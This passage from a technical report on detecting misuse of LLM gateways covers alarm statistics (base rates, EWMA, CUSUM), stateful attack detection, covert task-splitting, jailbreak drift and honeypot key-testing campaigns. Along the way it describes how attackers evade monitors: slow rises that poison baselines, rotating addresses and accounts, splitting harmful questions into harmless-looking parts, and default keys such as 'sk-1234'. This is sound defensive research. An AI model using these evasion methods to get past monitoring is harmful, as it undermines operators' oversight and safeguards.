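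Suppose five of the 250 keys belong to such people and have a block rate of 10%, or four blocks an hour each. The other 245 keys have a slightly lower block rate than before, so the expected total for the gateway is still 100 blocks an hour.

| Alarm on a key with | False alarms if all keys are alike (illustrative) | False alarms with five high-rate keys (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| More than one block | 15 an hour | 15 an hour |
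| At least three blocks | 2 an hour | 5 an hour |
| More than five blocks | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 an hour |

The overall block rate hasn't changed, but the strictest threshold now produces about 1,000 times as many false alarms. The number from the lowest threshold barely changes, since it was already producing alarms across the gateway. A team that tests the "more than five" threshold on a Poisson model will expect the alarm to be nearly silent, but it will go off every hour, mostly for the same five people. Comparing each key with its own history would help, although a key that averages 0.4 blocks an hour needs about a week of data before its average is reliable.

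### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Whether two false alarms an hour are tolerable depends on how many real attacks the team finds among them. Call one key's activity during one hour a key-hour. Let q be the share of key-hours that contain an attack, d the chance that an attack triggers the alarm, and a the chance that a harmless key-hour triggers it. Bayes' rule gives the precision of the alarm:

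precision = q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·a)

Suppose one key-hour in 25,000 contains an attack. With 250 keys, that is one attack every 100 hours. Suppose every attack triggers the "at least three" alarm. In those 100 hours, the alarm goes off once for the attack and about 198 times for harmless users, so its precision is about 0.5%. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all to find that one attack takes about 33 hours.

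For half of the alarms to be real, harmless key-hours must trigger the alarm about as rarely as attacks occur, here once in 25,000 key-hours. The "more than five" alarm meets this requirement if all keys are alike, and its precision would be about 91% if every attacker produced more than five blocks. With the five high-rate keys, it produces about 107 false alarms in the same 100 hours, and its precision falls to 0.9%.

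People tend to overlook how common an event is when they judge the evidence for it, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so two records in 100,000 are part of an attack. If a detector catches every one of them and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. That share falls to about 2% if it wrongly flags one in 1,000.

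Improving the catch rate does little for precision. In Axelsson's example, lowering the catch rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision from 66% to about 58%, while a hundredfold increase in false alarms reduces it to 2%. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector more than the ability to recognise attacks.

Axelsson had to guess how often intrusions occur, as he acknowledged, and nobody can give a general figure for LLM gateways either. The alarm's precision depends heavily on the assumed rate. If an attacker uses one of the 250 keys every hour, as might happen on a popular public chatbot, the "at least three" alarm has a precision of about 34%. The same rule can therefore be quite good on a public service but nearly useless inside a company, where attacks are rarer.

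Recent tests of AI security tools show the same drop in precision. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of a prompt-injection detector's alerts are correct when one prompt in 10 is an injection. For the same detector, the figure falls to 43.1% when one prompt in 100 is an injection and to 7% when one in 1,000 is.

Published evaluations can hide this drop. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of tools that look for compromised AI agents. In the test sets that mixed harmless and hostile samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. Abbasi and colleagues also tested their own detector, which ranked an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. Changing only the share of difficult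 harmless cases moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

Axelsson doubted that people would keep investigating such alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power station and factory operators suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. This evidence is indirect because the work is different. An analyst who can read the blocked prompts may be able to dismiss a false alarm in seconds, which a plant operator often can't do.

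When an alarm with 0.5% precision goes off, the chance that the given key-hour contains an attack rises from one in 25,000 to about one in 200. That is too low to justify suspending a customer, but the alarm is still a reasonable way to choose which keys to examine by other means, such as checking whether the prompts are variations on one forbidden request.

### Fixed thresholds and last week's traffic

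So far we have assumed that the normal level is known. In practice, a team has to estimate it from past traffic, and each way of estimating it makes some attacks easier to detect and others harder.

A fixed threshold is the simplest kind of alarm threshold. The team measures the mean and standard deviation of hourly blocks over a period it believes to be normal, uses them to set the threshold, and leaves it there. This works well for a sudden jump. If the threshold is 130 and blocks rise from 100 to 150 in one hour, the alarm goes off at the end of that hour. A fixed threshold also eventually catches a slow rise, because it doesn't move. If blocks rise from 100 by one each hour, with no chance variation, the count passes 130 in hour 31.

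A fixed threshold is unreliable if traffic was abnormal during the period used to set it. If an attacker was already adding 20 blocks an hour to the normal 100, the team will record a mean of 120 and set the threshold near 150 instead of 130. Harmless changes can also make a fixed threshold unreliable. If a new application permanently raises normal blocks to 140 an hour, the old threshold of 130 will produce an alarm in most hours until someone resets it.

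Comparing each hour with the same hour last week accounts for regular cycles, so Monday morning's blocks don't look unusual just because Sunday night was quiet. However, last week's count also varied by chance, so the difference between the two counts varies more than either count alone. In the simple example, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 instead of 10, so the alarm should go off at 42 blocks above last week's count instead of 30 above a known mean. Using the average for the same hour over the past four weeks lowers the threshold to about 34 blocks above that average.

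A jump of 50 blocks would still trigger either version, but a slow rise may never trigger it. If attackers add 10 blocks to each hour's total every week, the difference from the previous week is always about 10. After ten weeks the hourly total has doubled, but no comparison has looked unusual.

With this method, an attack raises the baseline for the same hour exactly one week later. If an attacker adds 100 blocks to the usual 100 at ten o'clock on Tuesday and the team doesn't remove them from the record, the baseline for that hour the following Tuesday will be 200. The attacker can then repeat the attack without triggering the alarm. Taking the median of several earlier weeks prevents this.

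### Averages that follow the traffic

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines all past hours but gives the recent ones more weight. If x is the number of blocks in hour i, the average z is

zᵢ = λ·xᵢ + (1 − λ)·zᵢ₋₁

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly older hours lose their influence. With λ = 0.2, the latest hour has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. The average starts at the normal mean μ. The alarm goes off when z exceeds

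μ + L·σ·√( λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ] )

where σ is the standard deviation of the hourly count and L sets how cautious the alarm is. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university lecture notes, derives this limit on the assumption that the hours are independent. The expression in square brackets approaches 1 after the first several hours, and the limit then stays almost constant.

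For the simple gateway, with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and L = 2.938, the limit settles at 109.79. This is much closer to the mean than the fixed threshold of 130 because averaging removes much of the hourly noise. If an attacker adds 20 blocks every hour, the average rises from 100 to 104, 107.2, 109.76 and then 111.8, crossing the limit in the fourth hour. The fixed threshold could easily miss all four hours.

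Teams can also use an EWMA as the baseline and compare each new hour with the average of the hours before it, treating that average as a forecast of the next value, as the lecture notes describe it. This baseline adjusts automatically when a new application permanently raises the normal level, but it also adjusts when an attacker raises the count gradually. With λ = 0.2, if blocks increase by one an hour, the average trails the latest count by only five, however high the count goes. To trigger a three-sigma alarm, an attacker would have to add more than about six blocks every hour. In the first version, which compares the average with a fixed mean, a rise of one block an hour triggers the alarm in hour 14.

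A single burst also temporarily inflates an EWMA baseline. One hour with 100 extra blocks raises the average by 20. This effect shrinks by a fifth each hour and falls below one block after about 14 hours. A second attack during the first few of those hours is harder to detect.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed the normal level. It first expresses each hour's count in standard deviations, as y = (x − μ)/σ, and then updates the total:

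Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The alarm goes off when the total C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, makes the total drift back towards zero in normal hours, and the total can never go below zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an attacker who adds 20 blocks every hour raises y by 2, which adds 1.5 to the total each hour. After four hours, the total is 6 and the alarm goes off.

The table gives the average number of hours before each method raises an alarm after a lasting rise. The averages come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, and assume independent, bell-shaped data with a known mean and standard deviation. For blocks at the simple gateway, they are only illustrative.

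| Extra blocks every hour | In standard deviations | Fixed three-sigma limit | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0 | 370 hours | 465 hours | 465 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 | 155 hours | 40 hours | 38 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 44 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 | 2 | 6.3 hours | 3.7 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 30 | 3 | 2.0 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 50 | 5 | 1.0 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.7 hours |

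All three methods here also raise an alarm when blocks fall unusually low, which could reveal a deleted guardrail.

EWMA and CUSUM detect small, lasting rises much faster than the fixed limit does, but the fixed limit detects large rises faster. A one-hour burst of 50 extra blocks raises a CUSUM from zero to 4.5, just below its limit, and the total then starts to fall. A fixed limit would catch that burst immediately. According to the textbook chapter, factories often run a CUSUM and a fixed limit side by side for this reason, and a gateway could do the same with little extra work.

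For the slow rise of one block an hour, the CUSUM raises its alarm in hour 15, about half the time the fixed threshold needs. This works only because μ stays fixed. If the team recalculates μ from recent traffic every few hours, the slow rise becomes part of the baseline and the total stops growing.

Attacks in the training period raise both the mean and the standard deviation of a CUSUM's baseline, so every later excess looks smaller. Too little clean data can instead make false alarms more frequent. In the chapter's simulation of the usual way of estimating a standard deviation in a factory, the estimate was too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. In one example with 100 observations to learn from, the multiplier L for an EWMA had to rise from 2.938 to about 3.38 to give 90% confidence that false alarms would be as rare as intended.

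Axelsson pointed out that attackers can deliberately contaminate a baseline by gradually training a detector to treat their activity as normal. The safest protection is a baseline that attackers can't influence. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) used one in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, which applied a CUSUM inside a single prompt. They tracked a language model's uncertainty about each next token and looked for a lasting rise as a sign of machine-generated jailbreak text. Their baseline came from the system prompt, which contains the operator's fixed instructions and isn't controlled by users. They calculated it from medians, as PromptGate does.

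On one model, 79.6% of the detector's triggers fell inside the hostile text, compared with 17% to 46% for older methods. This supports using a CUSUM to find where a sequence changes, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues didn't test it on counts of blocked requests. The closest thing a gateway has to the system prompt is a set of past hours that an analyst has checked for attacks.

A CUSUM for each key could also catch an attacker who stays under Elastic's threshold by sending one forbidden prompt every 13 minutes, or about 4.6 an hour. If the team adds up each key's blocks, subtracts two every hour and raises an alarm when the total exceeds five, the attacker's total grows by about 2.6 an hour and passes five in the second hour. If all 250 keys are alike, false alarms are even rarer than with the "more than five" rule. But the total for each of the five high-rate keys grows by about two an hour from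 harmless blocks, which triggers a false alarm about every three hours unless the team gives that key a larger allowance based on its own history.

For the gateway as a whole, too, a method that is better at detecting small changes in the block rate will more often detect harmless ones. If f rises from 1% to 1.1% and stays there, the gateway blocks about ten more harmless requests an hour. A CUSUM will detect that increase in about ten hours on average, just as it would detect an attacker who adds ten blocks an hour.

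## What experiments show about attacks that need many attempts

A guardrail block records a failed attempt. A forbidden prompt that gets past the guardrail appears in the log as an ordinary request, so a team that counts blocks sees only the attacker's failures. The count gives more warning when an attacker fails more times before the first success.

### How many blocks come before a bypass

Suppose each attempt has the same chance q of getting past the guardrail, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. The chance that the first six attempts all fail is then

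(1 − q)⁶

If each attempt independently has probability q of bypassing the guardrail and is otherwise blocked, the average number of blocks before the first bypass is (1 − q)/q. Six blocks trigger Elastic's "more than five" rules, and two trigger its "more than one" rule.

| Chance that an attempt passes (q) | At least two blocks before the first bypass | At least six blocks before the first bypass | Average blocks before the first bypass |
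|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 89% | 49 |
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 9 |
| 50% | 25% | 2% | 1 |

The alarm works best when the guardrail is strong. If 2% of attempts pass, an attacker will usually trigger it before getting anything through. If half of them pass, the attacker has a 75% chance of succeeding within two tries, and an alarm that requires more than five blocks almost never goes off in time. A threshold of two blocks triggers the alarm earlier, but on the imaginary gateway with 250 keys it produced 360 false alarms a day.

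PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections in the BELLS-O benchmark, so its q is 7.9%. An attacker would have a 61% chance of being blocked six times before getting past it. Among the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested at a 1% false positive rate, the best average catch rate was 41.6%, which would make that chance 0.5%. These catch rates are averages over many different prompts, so they only roughly indicate how one persistent attacker would fare.

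The sixth block must also come early enough for a defender to act on it. Elastic's rules run every 10 minutes. An attacker who starts at 9:01 and sends a prompt every 30 seconds can reach six blocks before 9:04, but will have made 18 attempts when the rule runs at 9:10. The chance that all 18 failed is 70% if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and 15% if each has a 10% chance.

Real attackers don't have a constant q, because they learn from each block. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 2% and doubles with every attempt, the chance of six blocks in a row is 18%, compared with 89% if it stayed at 2%. Attackers also differ in skill. If half of them have a q of 2% and the other half 50%, the average is 26%, and the formula gives a 16% chance of six blocks in a row for that average. But 45% of these attackers would be blocked six times in a row, and about 98% of those would be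 the less skilled ones.

Attempts are also not independent. A filter that always classifies the same text the same way will block a resent prompt every time, so a program stuck in a loop can produce fifty blocks with no chance of a bypass. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum produces no blocks. An attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it, so the blocks stop, but they also stop when someone gives up. The prompts that passed right after a run of blocks are therefore worth reading.

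### Detecting the search in image classifiers

Besides counting failures, defenders can detect an attack that takes many attempts by looking for signs of the attacker's search. Researchers have looked for such signs in attacks on image classifiers, which are models that assign a picture to a category. The attacker wants an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier mislabels it. If the classifier runs on someone else's server and returns only a label, the attacker can search for the right alteration by sending thousands of nearly identical pictures.

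*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a system that uses this repetition to detect the attack. The detection is stateful, meaning that it judges each request together with the caller's earlier requests. The system turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers, and stores the lists for each account. When a new picture arrives, the system finds the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and calculates their average distance from it. If the average is small, the account is probably sending variations on one picture, and the system flags it.

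Researchers tested a detector that compares each submitted picture with earlier ones, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 6,377 detections over about 325,200 queries and the other 288 over about 14,720. Both averaged about one detection for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears its memory after each detection, so it was flagging the attacks almost as soon as it could.

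Chen and colleagues assumed that the service would close an account after each detection. An attacker would then need 288 accounts to produce one mislabelled picture with the second attack. The researchers also modified the attacks to make them harder to detect. The least detected of these still triggered 82 detections per success on average, and it worked only 14% of the time. They estimated that staying undetected on a single account would raise an attacker's spending from $20 to about $1,500 per picture.

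The detector cannot catch an attacker who prepares the picture on a similar model elsewhere and sends only the finished version. Counting blocked requests has the same weakness when an attacker starts with a jailbreak that already works.

Keeping a separate history for each account also helps attackers who can open new accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compared each picture with recent ones from all accounts. The system computes a set of short codes from pieces of each picture and flags the picture if too many of its codes match those of an earlier one. It detected most attacks after two to six queries. The exception, an attack that starts from a different picture, took just under 40 queries on average to detect.

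*Blacklight* flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except that one, while the older detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2%. The older detector clears its memory after each detection and then waits for 50 more pictures, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. A single detection is enough if the service closes the account and the attacker can't easily open another. When attackers carried on after detection, *Blacklight* stopped every attack by rejecting each flagged query, while 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the older detector.

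Any detector that looks for similar requests will also flag some honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit for a simple detector that rounds each value in a picture to the nearest whole number and flags a picture if it rounds to the same result as an earlier one. The limit is

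detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ · (1 − α)

where α is the share of harmless queries flagged, β is the typical size of the attacker's alterations, d is the number of values in a picture and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a "picture" with only one value, a β of 0.5 and an α of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 68% of attack queries. Raising α to 10% lifts the limit to 71%, while doubling the size of the alterations lowers it to 38%. For real pictures, which have thousands of values, this formula gives a limit close to 100%. It therefore shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

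Their experiments are better evidence that the trade-off matters in practice. They tested *Blacklight* and another detector on a million pictures from each of two collections, though they extrapolated one of the false-positive rates from 100,000 pictures. Whatever the threshold, catching more attack queries meant flagging more harmless pictures. Larger alterations made the trade-off worse.

### What doesn't carry over to text

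An adversarial image has to stay close to the original so that people don't notice the change, but an attacker can reword a forbidden request completely. A text detector would therefore have to compare meanings. Chen and colleagues noted that other uses would need their own way of measuring similarity, and Li and colleagues left language to future work.

Harmless prompts also resemble each other much more often than unrelated pictures do. A company may send the same 500-word prompt all day and change only the customer's name. The 0.1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a gateway. Even at that rate, a gateway that receives 10,000 harmless requests an hour would wrongly flag ten of them.

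Another difference is that the image attacks took thousands of queries, while someone with a 10% chance of passing a guardrail on each attempt needs ten attempts on average. A detector that waits for 50 earlier requests would usually miss this person.

A gateway has one advantage over these image detectors, because it has a record of which requests its guardrail blocked. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes that applications monitor for several kinds of misuse, including repeated attempts to bypass refusals. A gateway could do this by comparing each new prompt with the same caller's recently blocked prompts and flagging any near-copy that passes the guardrail.

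The image studies give some reason to try this method, but they don't show how many false alarms it would produce when applied to prompts. An honest user who rewords a wrongly blocked question would look the same as an attacker who has just succeeded. The method would at least direct an analyst to the request that passed, which a count of blocks can't do.

Some evidence suggests that a long search for a working attack can leave detectable signs on language models too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that an automated attack on deployed classifiers triggered many flags, and its researchers recommended monitoring across many requests as well as checking each one.

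### Judging a user's prompts together

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies misuse in which someone splits a harmful task into smaller questions that each look harmless. A filter that reads one prompt at a time may have nothing to block.

To get harmful questions that a weak model couldn't answer alone, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a model with safety training refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the questions met these criteria, including 50 in biology. A weak model with no safeguards then split each question into parts, put them to a stronger model and worked out an answer from the replies.

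When Brown and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the biology questions directly, it answered 3% correctly because it refused most of them. Splitting the questions raised that to 46%. For GPT-5, released in 2025, splitting them raised the rate from 1.3% to about 51%. The questions were multiple-choice, so these figures include some lucky guesses and don't measure whether anyone could carry out a harmful project.

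The method still failed often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of the smaller questions and GPT-5 answered 48%. Their refusals would not have raised the guardrail's block rate.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether detectors could tell these smaller questions from harmless ones, which they made by splitting up questions on related subjects that models normally answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on the split-up questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After extra training on a fifth of the prompts, these scores rose to 0.76 and 0.89.

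The next test assessed users instead of single prompts. Each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 prompts. The system selected up to 30 that looked most suspicious and used a language model to judge whether together they suggested misuse. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A longer history therefore helped little unless the model could connect the prompts.

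A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 21% of harmful users while flagging 1% of harmless ones. A detector with an AUC of 0.71 would catch about 6% at the same false-alarm rate. If one user in 1,000 were harmful, about 2% of the users flagged by the better detector would be harmful. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that even a large improvement in AUC may not justify automatic bans.

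The harmless users in the experiment also asked about hazardous subjects, which made them harder to tell apart from attackers than most users of a company's chatbot would be. But the experiment was easier than ordinary monitoring in another respect, because the training data came from the same kind of attack as the test. False positives rose considerably with every classifier Brown and colleagues used when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history.

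Their method assumes that the provider can link a person's requests across sessions. They acknowledge that an attacker could spread the work over several accounts, though each new one takes effort and may need a separate payment method or identity check. They also note that Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign partly by banning the accounts involved. Anthropic didn't specify in its report how the attackers divided their work between accounts, so the case shows that banning accounts can help, but not how well it works against an attacker who keeps switching accounts.

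A gateway can have the opposite problem when all of a chatbot's customers share one key. A model that processes the key's most suspicious prompts together could find a pattern in unrelated requests from different people. To use this method safely, the gateway would need the application to pass on a reliable identifier for each customer.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent uses tools such as email. Some of the harmful conversations contained a task that the user had split into harmless-looking requests, and others contained an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well by the usual measure, AUC, scoring 0.95 on split-up tasks and 0.99 on hidden instructions.

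They also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. A flag counted only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and when it carried out the harmful goal. By this measure, all the monitors did poorly on split-up tasks, even though the typical window was 10 messages long. A monitor can therefore correctly label a conversation as harmful but do so too late to prevent the harm, or so early that it interrupts the agent before it has done anything harmful.

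These results come from single conversations. In many of them, a language model wrote most of the text, playing both the agent and its tools. The results don't show how well a monitor would follow one person across several days of requests, but they suggest that tests of gateway alarms should record whether an alert occurred and when the first one did.

### What happens to the count when attacks change

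*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how a guardrail's ability to catch attacks changes as people invent new jailbreaks. The discussion so far has treated that ability as fixed. The paper's dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked, and Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day.

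A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the following nine months, rising from 0.2% to 5.5%. If attackers made 1,000 attempts a month throughout, blocks would fall from 998 to 945 and missed jailbreaks would rise from two to 55. The security team could easily mistake the roughly 5% drop in blocks for a quiet month, although about 27 times as many jailbreaks were getting through.

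The same change makes repeated blocks a less reliable warning. With a constant q of 0.2%, an attacker has a 99% chance of being blocked six times before a bypass. At 5.5%, the chance is 71%. The real chance is probably lower still, because people share jailbreaks. Once a prompt works against a particular filter, others can copy it without failing first.

Piet and colleagues retrained the detector each week, labelling the new prompts with its own verdicts. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. It did as well as a detector retrained on human labels, apparently because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for its own labels to remain accurate.

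Retraining the detector on its own labels worked much less well against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in the training data, and it caught only 9% of one and 12% of the other. A second method, which checks whether a suspected jailbreak also makes a model answer other harmful questions, caught 40% and 59%. It is slower and less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so they suggest using it alongside the first to find new types for analysts to examine.

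A team that watches the number of blocked requests could mistake a switch to an unfamiliar attack for the end of an attack. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month with familiar jailbreaks and the guardrail blocks 998. If they make the same number of attempts with the type it catches only 9% of the time, it blocks 90 and lets 910 through, though the model may still refuse some of those.

The count could then jump when the guardrail improves. If the team adds examples of the new jailbreak to the training data and the catch rate rises to 99%, the same 1,000 attempts will produce 990 blocks, 11 times as many as the month before. An alarm would make the attack appear to have started on the day of the update, although it had started earlier. The team could find out how long the attack had been going on by running the new filter on stored prompts from before the update.

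The study covers only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that others can reuse for different requests. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and so don't adapt to it. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% therefore applies to one detector and jailbreaks from 2023, and a team needs to measure how often its own guardrail misses recent attacks.

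## Failed authentication in observed attacks on gateways

Everyone who triggered a guardrail in those experiments could already send requests to the model. An outsider first needs a key that the gateway accepts. If the gateway generates its keys at random, a burst of failed authentications that looks like someone guessing keys almost certainly has another cause.

### Why guessing a random key fails

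A key with 128 random bits can have 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different values. An attacker who tries 1,000 of them a second would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ (1,000 × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds a year) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ years

to try them all, and on average half that time to find one particular key. If the gateway has issued 10,000 keys and any of them will do, the average wait is still about 10²⁴ years.

A long key gives no protection unless it is also random. An attacker could try every key with 32 random bits in about 50 days, though this would add 3.6 million failures an hour to the log. A key that an administrator copied from an instruction manual has no randomness, because the attacker can read the same manual.

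A burst of failures therefore more plausibly comes from someone testing a list of leaked, default or placeholder keys, or from a broken program that keeps sending a key the gateway no longer accepts. Such lists can be short. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* covers attacks on honeypots, which are decoy servers that record whatever strangers send them. The attackers tried 47 different keys, all obvious defaults such as "sk-admin" and "sk-changeme", and sent another 64 requests with an empty key.

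An attacker trying one key per second would try 47 keys in less than a minute, which is too short a time to trigger Metis' rule for rejected keys.

### Which keys came from which addresses

Counting the distinct keys and the distinct addresses in a burst helps to narrow down its cause.

Many keys from one address suggest that someone is trying keys from a list. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded one address sending "hello" about 23,000 times to a honeypot that imitated a LiteLLM gateway. The sender asked for 31 models and cycled through 40 keys. If it spread the requests evenly, it tried each combination of key and model about 19 times. One try would have shown whether a combination worked, so the program was probably repeating its rounds or ignoring the responses. A company's shared office address can also send many keys, but most of them should be valid.

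Requests that use the same key from many addresses can come from a single attacker who keeps changing machines. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,704 requests from 19 addresses, all carrying the key "sk-1234". Each address appeared on only one day and typically sent exactly 159 requests. All the requests listed the same version of a desktop browser as their source, which Zenity Labs took as a sign that one automated tool was rotating through addresses.

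A rule that alerts on more than 200 failures per address per day would have missed this activity on a gateway that rejected the key. Grouping the failures by a hash of the rejected key would have put all 2,704 in one group. Blocking each address after its first day would not have helped, because none of the addresses returned.

Repeated requests from one address with the same invalid key usually come from a broken client, such as a program whose key has expired. But a thief's program produces the same pattern after the owner revokes a stolen key. Zuplo's *API key authentication* explains that its gateway caches the result of a key check for ten seconds by default, so a revoked key can keep working for that long. After that, every request the thief sends with the key gets a 401.

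If failed requests with a revoked key come from an address that the key's owner never used, they are strong evidence that the key was stolen, and earlier successful requests from the same address may show when the misuse began. A team can check this only if it keeps the hashes of revoked keys, because otherwise it can't tell a revoked key from an invented one.

The key that has stopped working can also be the gateway's own key for a provider. Every application that depends on it then fails at once, and the 401s are spread across many callers and addresses, much as in a distributed attack. Cloudflare's *Troubleshooting* lists a separate error code, 2009, for keys that the provider rejected, which helps distinguish this failure from an attack.

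An attacker with enough addresses can evade failure counts kept per address and per key. Someone testing 5,000 leaked keys through 1,000 addresses needs to send only five keys from each address, and each key only once. A count for the whole gateway would still show 5,000 failures, but not that they came from one person.

### Probing without rejected keys

The largest published set of observations comes from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. Its honeypots imitated Ollama, a program for running language models locally, and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these (88%) in the eleven days from December 28. One averaged about 189 sessions an hour and the other about 116.

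The senders tried more than 73 model endpoints, using both OpenAI and Google request formats. GreyNoise concluded that they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would give free access to commercial models. They sent "hi" 32,716 times and "How many states are there in the United States?" 27,778 times. They sent the five most common prompts 88,570 times in total, which is more than the number of sessions in the campaign, so some sessions probably contained several prompts.

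A content guardrail would have had almost nothing to block in the requests from the two addresses. On the hypothetical gateway that handles 10,000 requests an hour and blocks 100 of them, the two addresses together would have added about 305 harmless requests an hour, lowering the block rate from 1% to 0.97%.

The honeypots may not have rejected any keys either, because Ollama has no authentication by default. GreyNoise's published summary gives no count of failed authentications. Its figures therefore support claims of probing but not of key testing.

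If the same program had no key and targeted a gateway that requires one, every request would fail, and a rule that counts failures per address would detect 189 in an hour. At these average rates, Metis' rule would miss both addresses even if their failures were combined, because 305 an hour is below its threshold.

GreyNoise recommends alerts on rapid requests to many models and on the test questions themselves. The first is more useful, because an ordinary application uses only a few models and an attacker can easily change the question. However, Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same prompt in other honeypot logs and interpreted it as a search for open models to use, "not necessarily to exploit them". An alert on "hi" would be useless on a public chatbot because customers often type it.

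### Placeholder keys in Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The security company Pillar Security found evidence of actual key testing. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes 35,000 attack sessions on the company's honeypot over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. One address tested placeholder keys such as "sk-test-1234" and "dev-token", listed the available models and assessed the quality of their answers. That address was also the less busy of GreyNoise's two addresses.

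The tests typically came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel inferred that the operators either watched public scan results or ran their own scanners. They linked the address to silver.inc, a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts they put at 40% to 60%.

These operators treated working keys as something to sell. They seem to have cared less about guardrails, although Cohen and Fogel also list jailbreak phrases and attempts to extract system prompts among the techniques they saw. Cohen and Fogel don't report how many sessions contained those phrases or how many contained placeholder keys, so the 35,000 sessions can't be used as a count of rejected keys. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against MCP servers. The shared address shows that its operator tested keys elsewhere in the same period,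 but it doesn't prove that the operator tested them on GreyNoise's honeypots.

Cohen and Fogel advise security teams to alert on keys that look like placeholders. This is better than waiting for a burst, because a single attempt triggers the alert. A developer who pastes an example key from a manual will also trigger it, but that explanation is less likely when the request comes from an outside address.

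If a gateway logs only hashes of keys, a team can hash "sk-1234" in advance and look for an exact match, but the team can't tell from a hash whether a key began with "sk-test". The gateway would have to check for such patterns before hashing the key and record only the result.

### When the default key works

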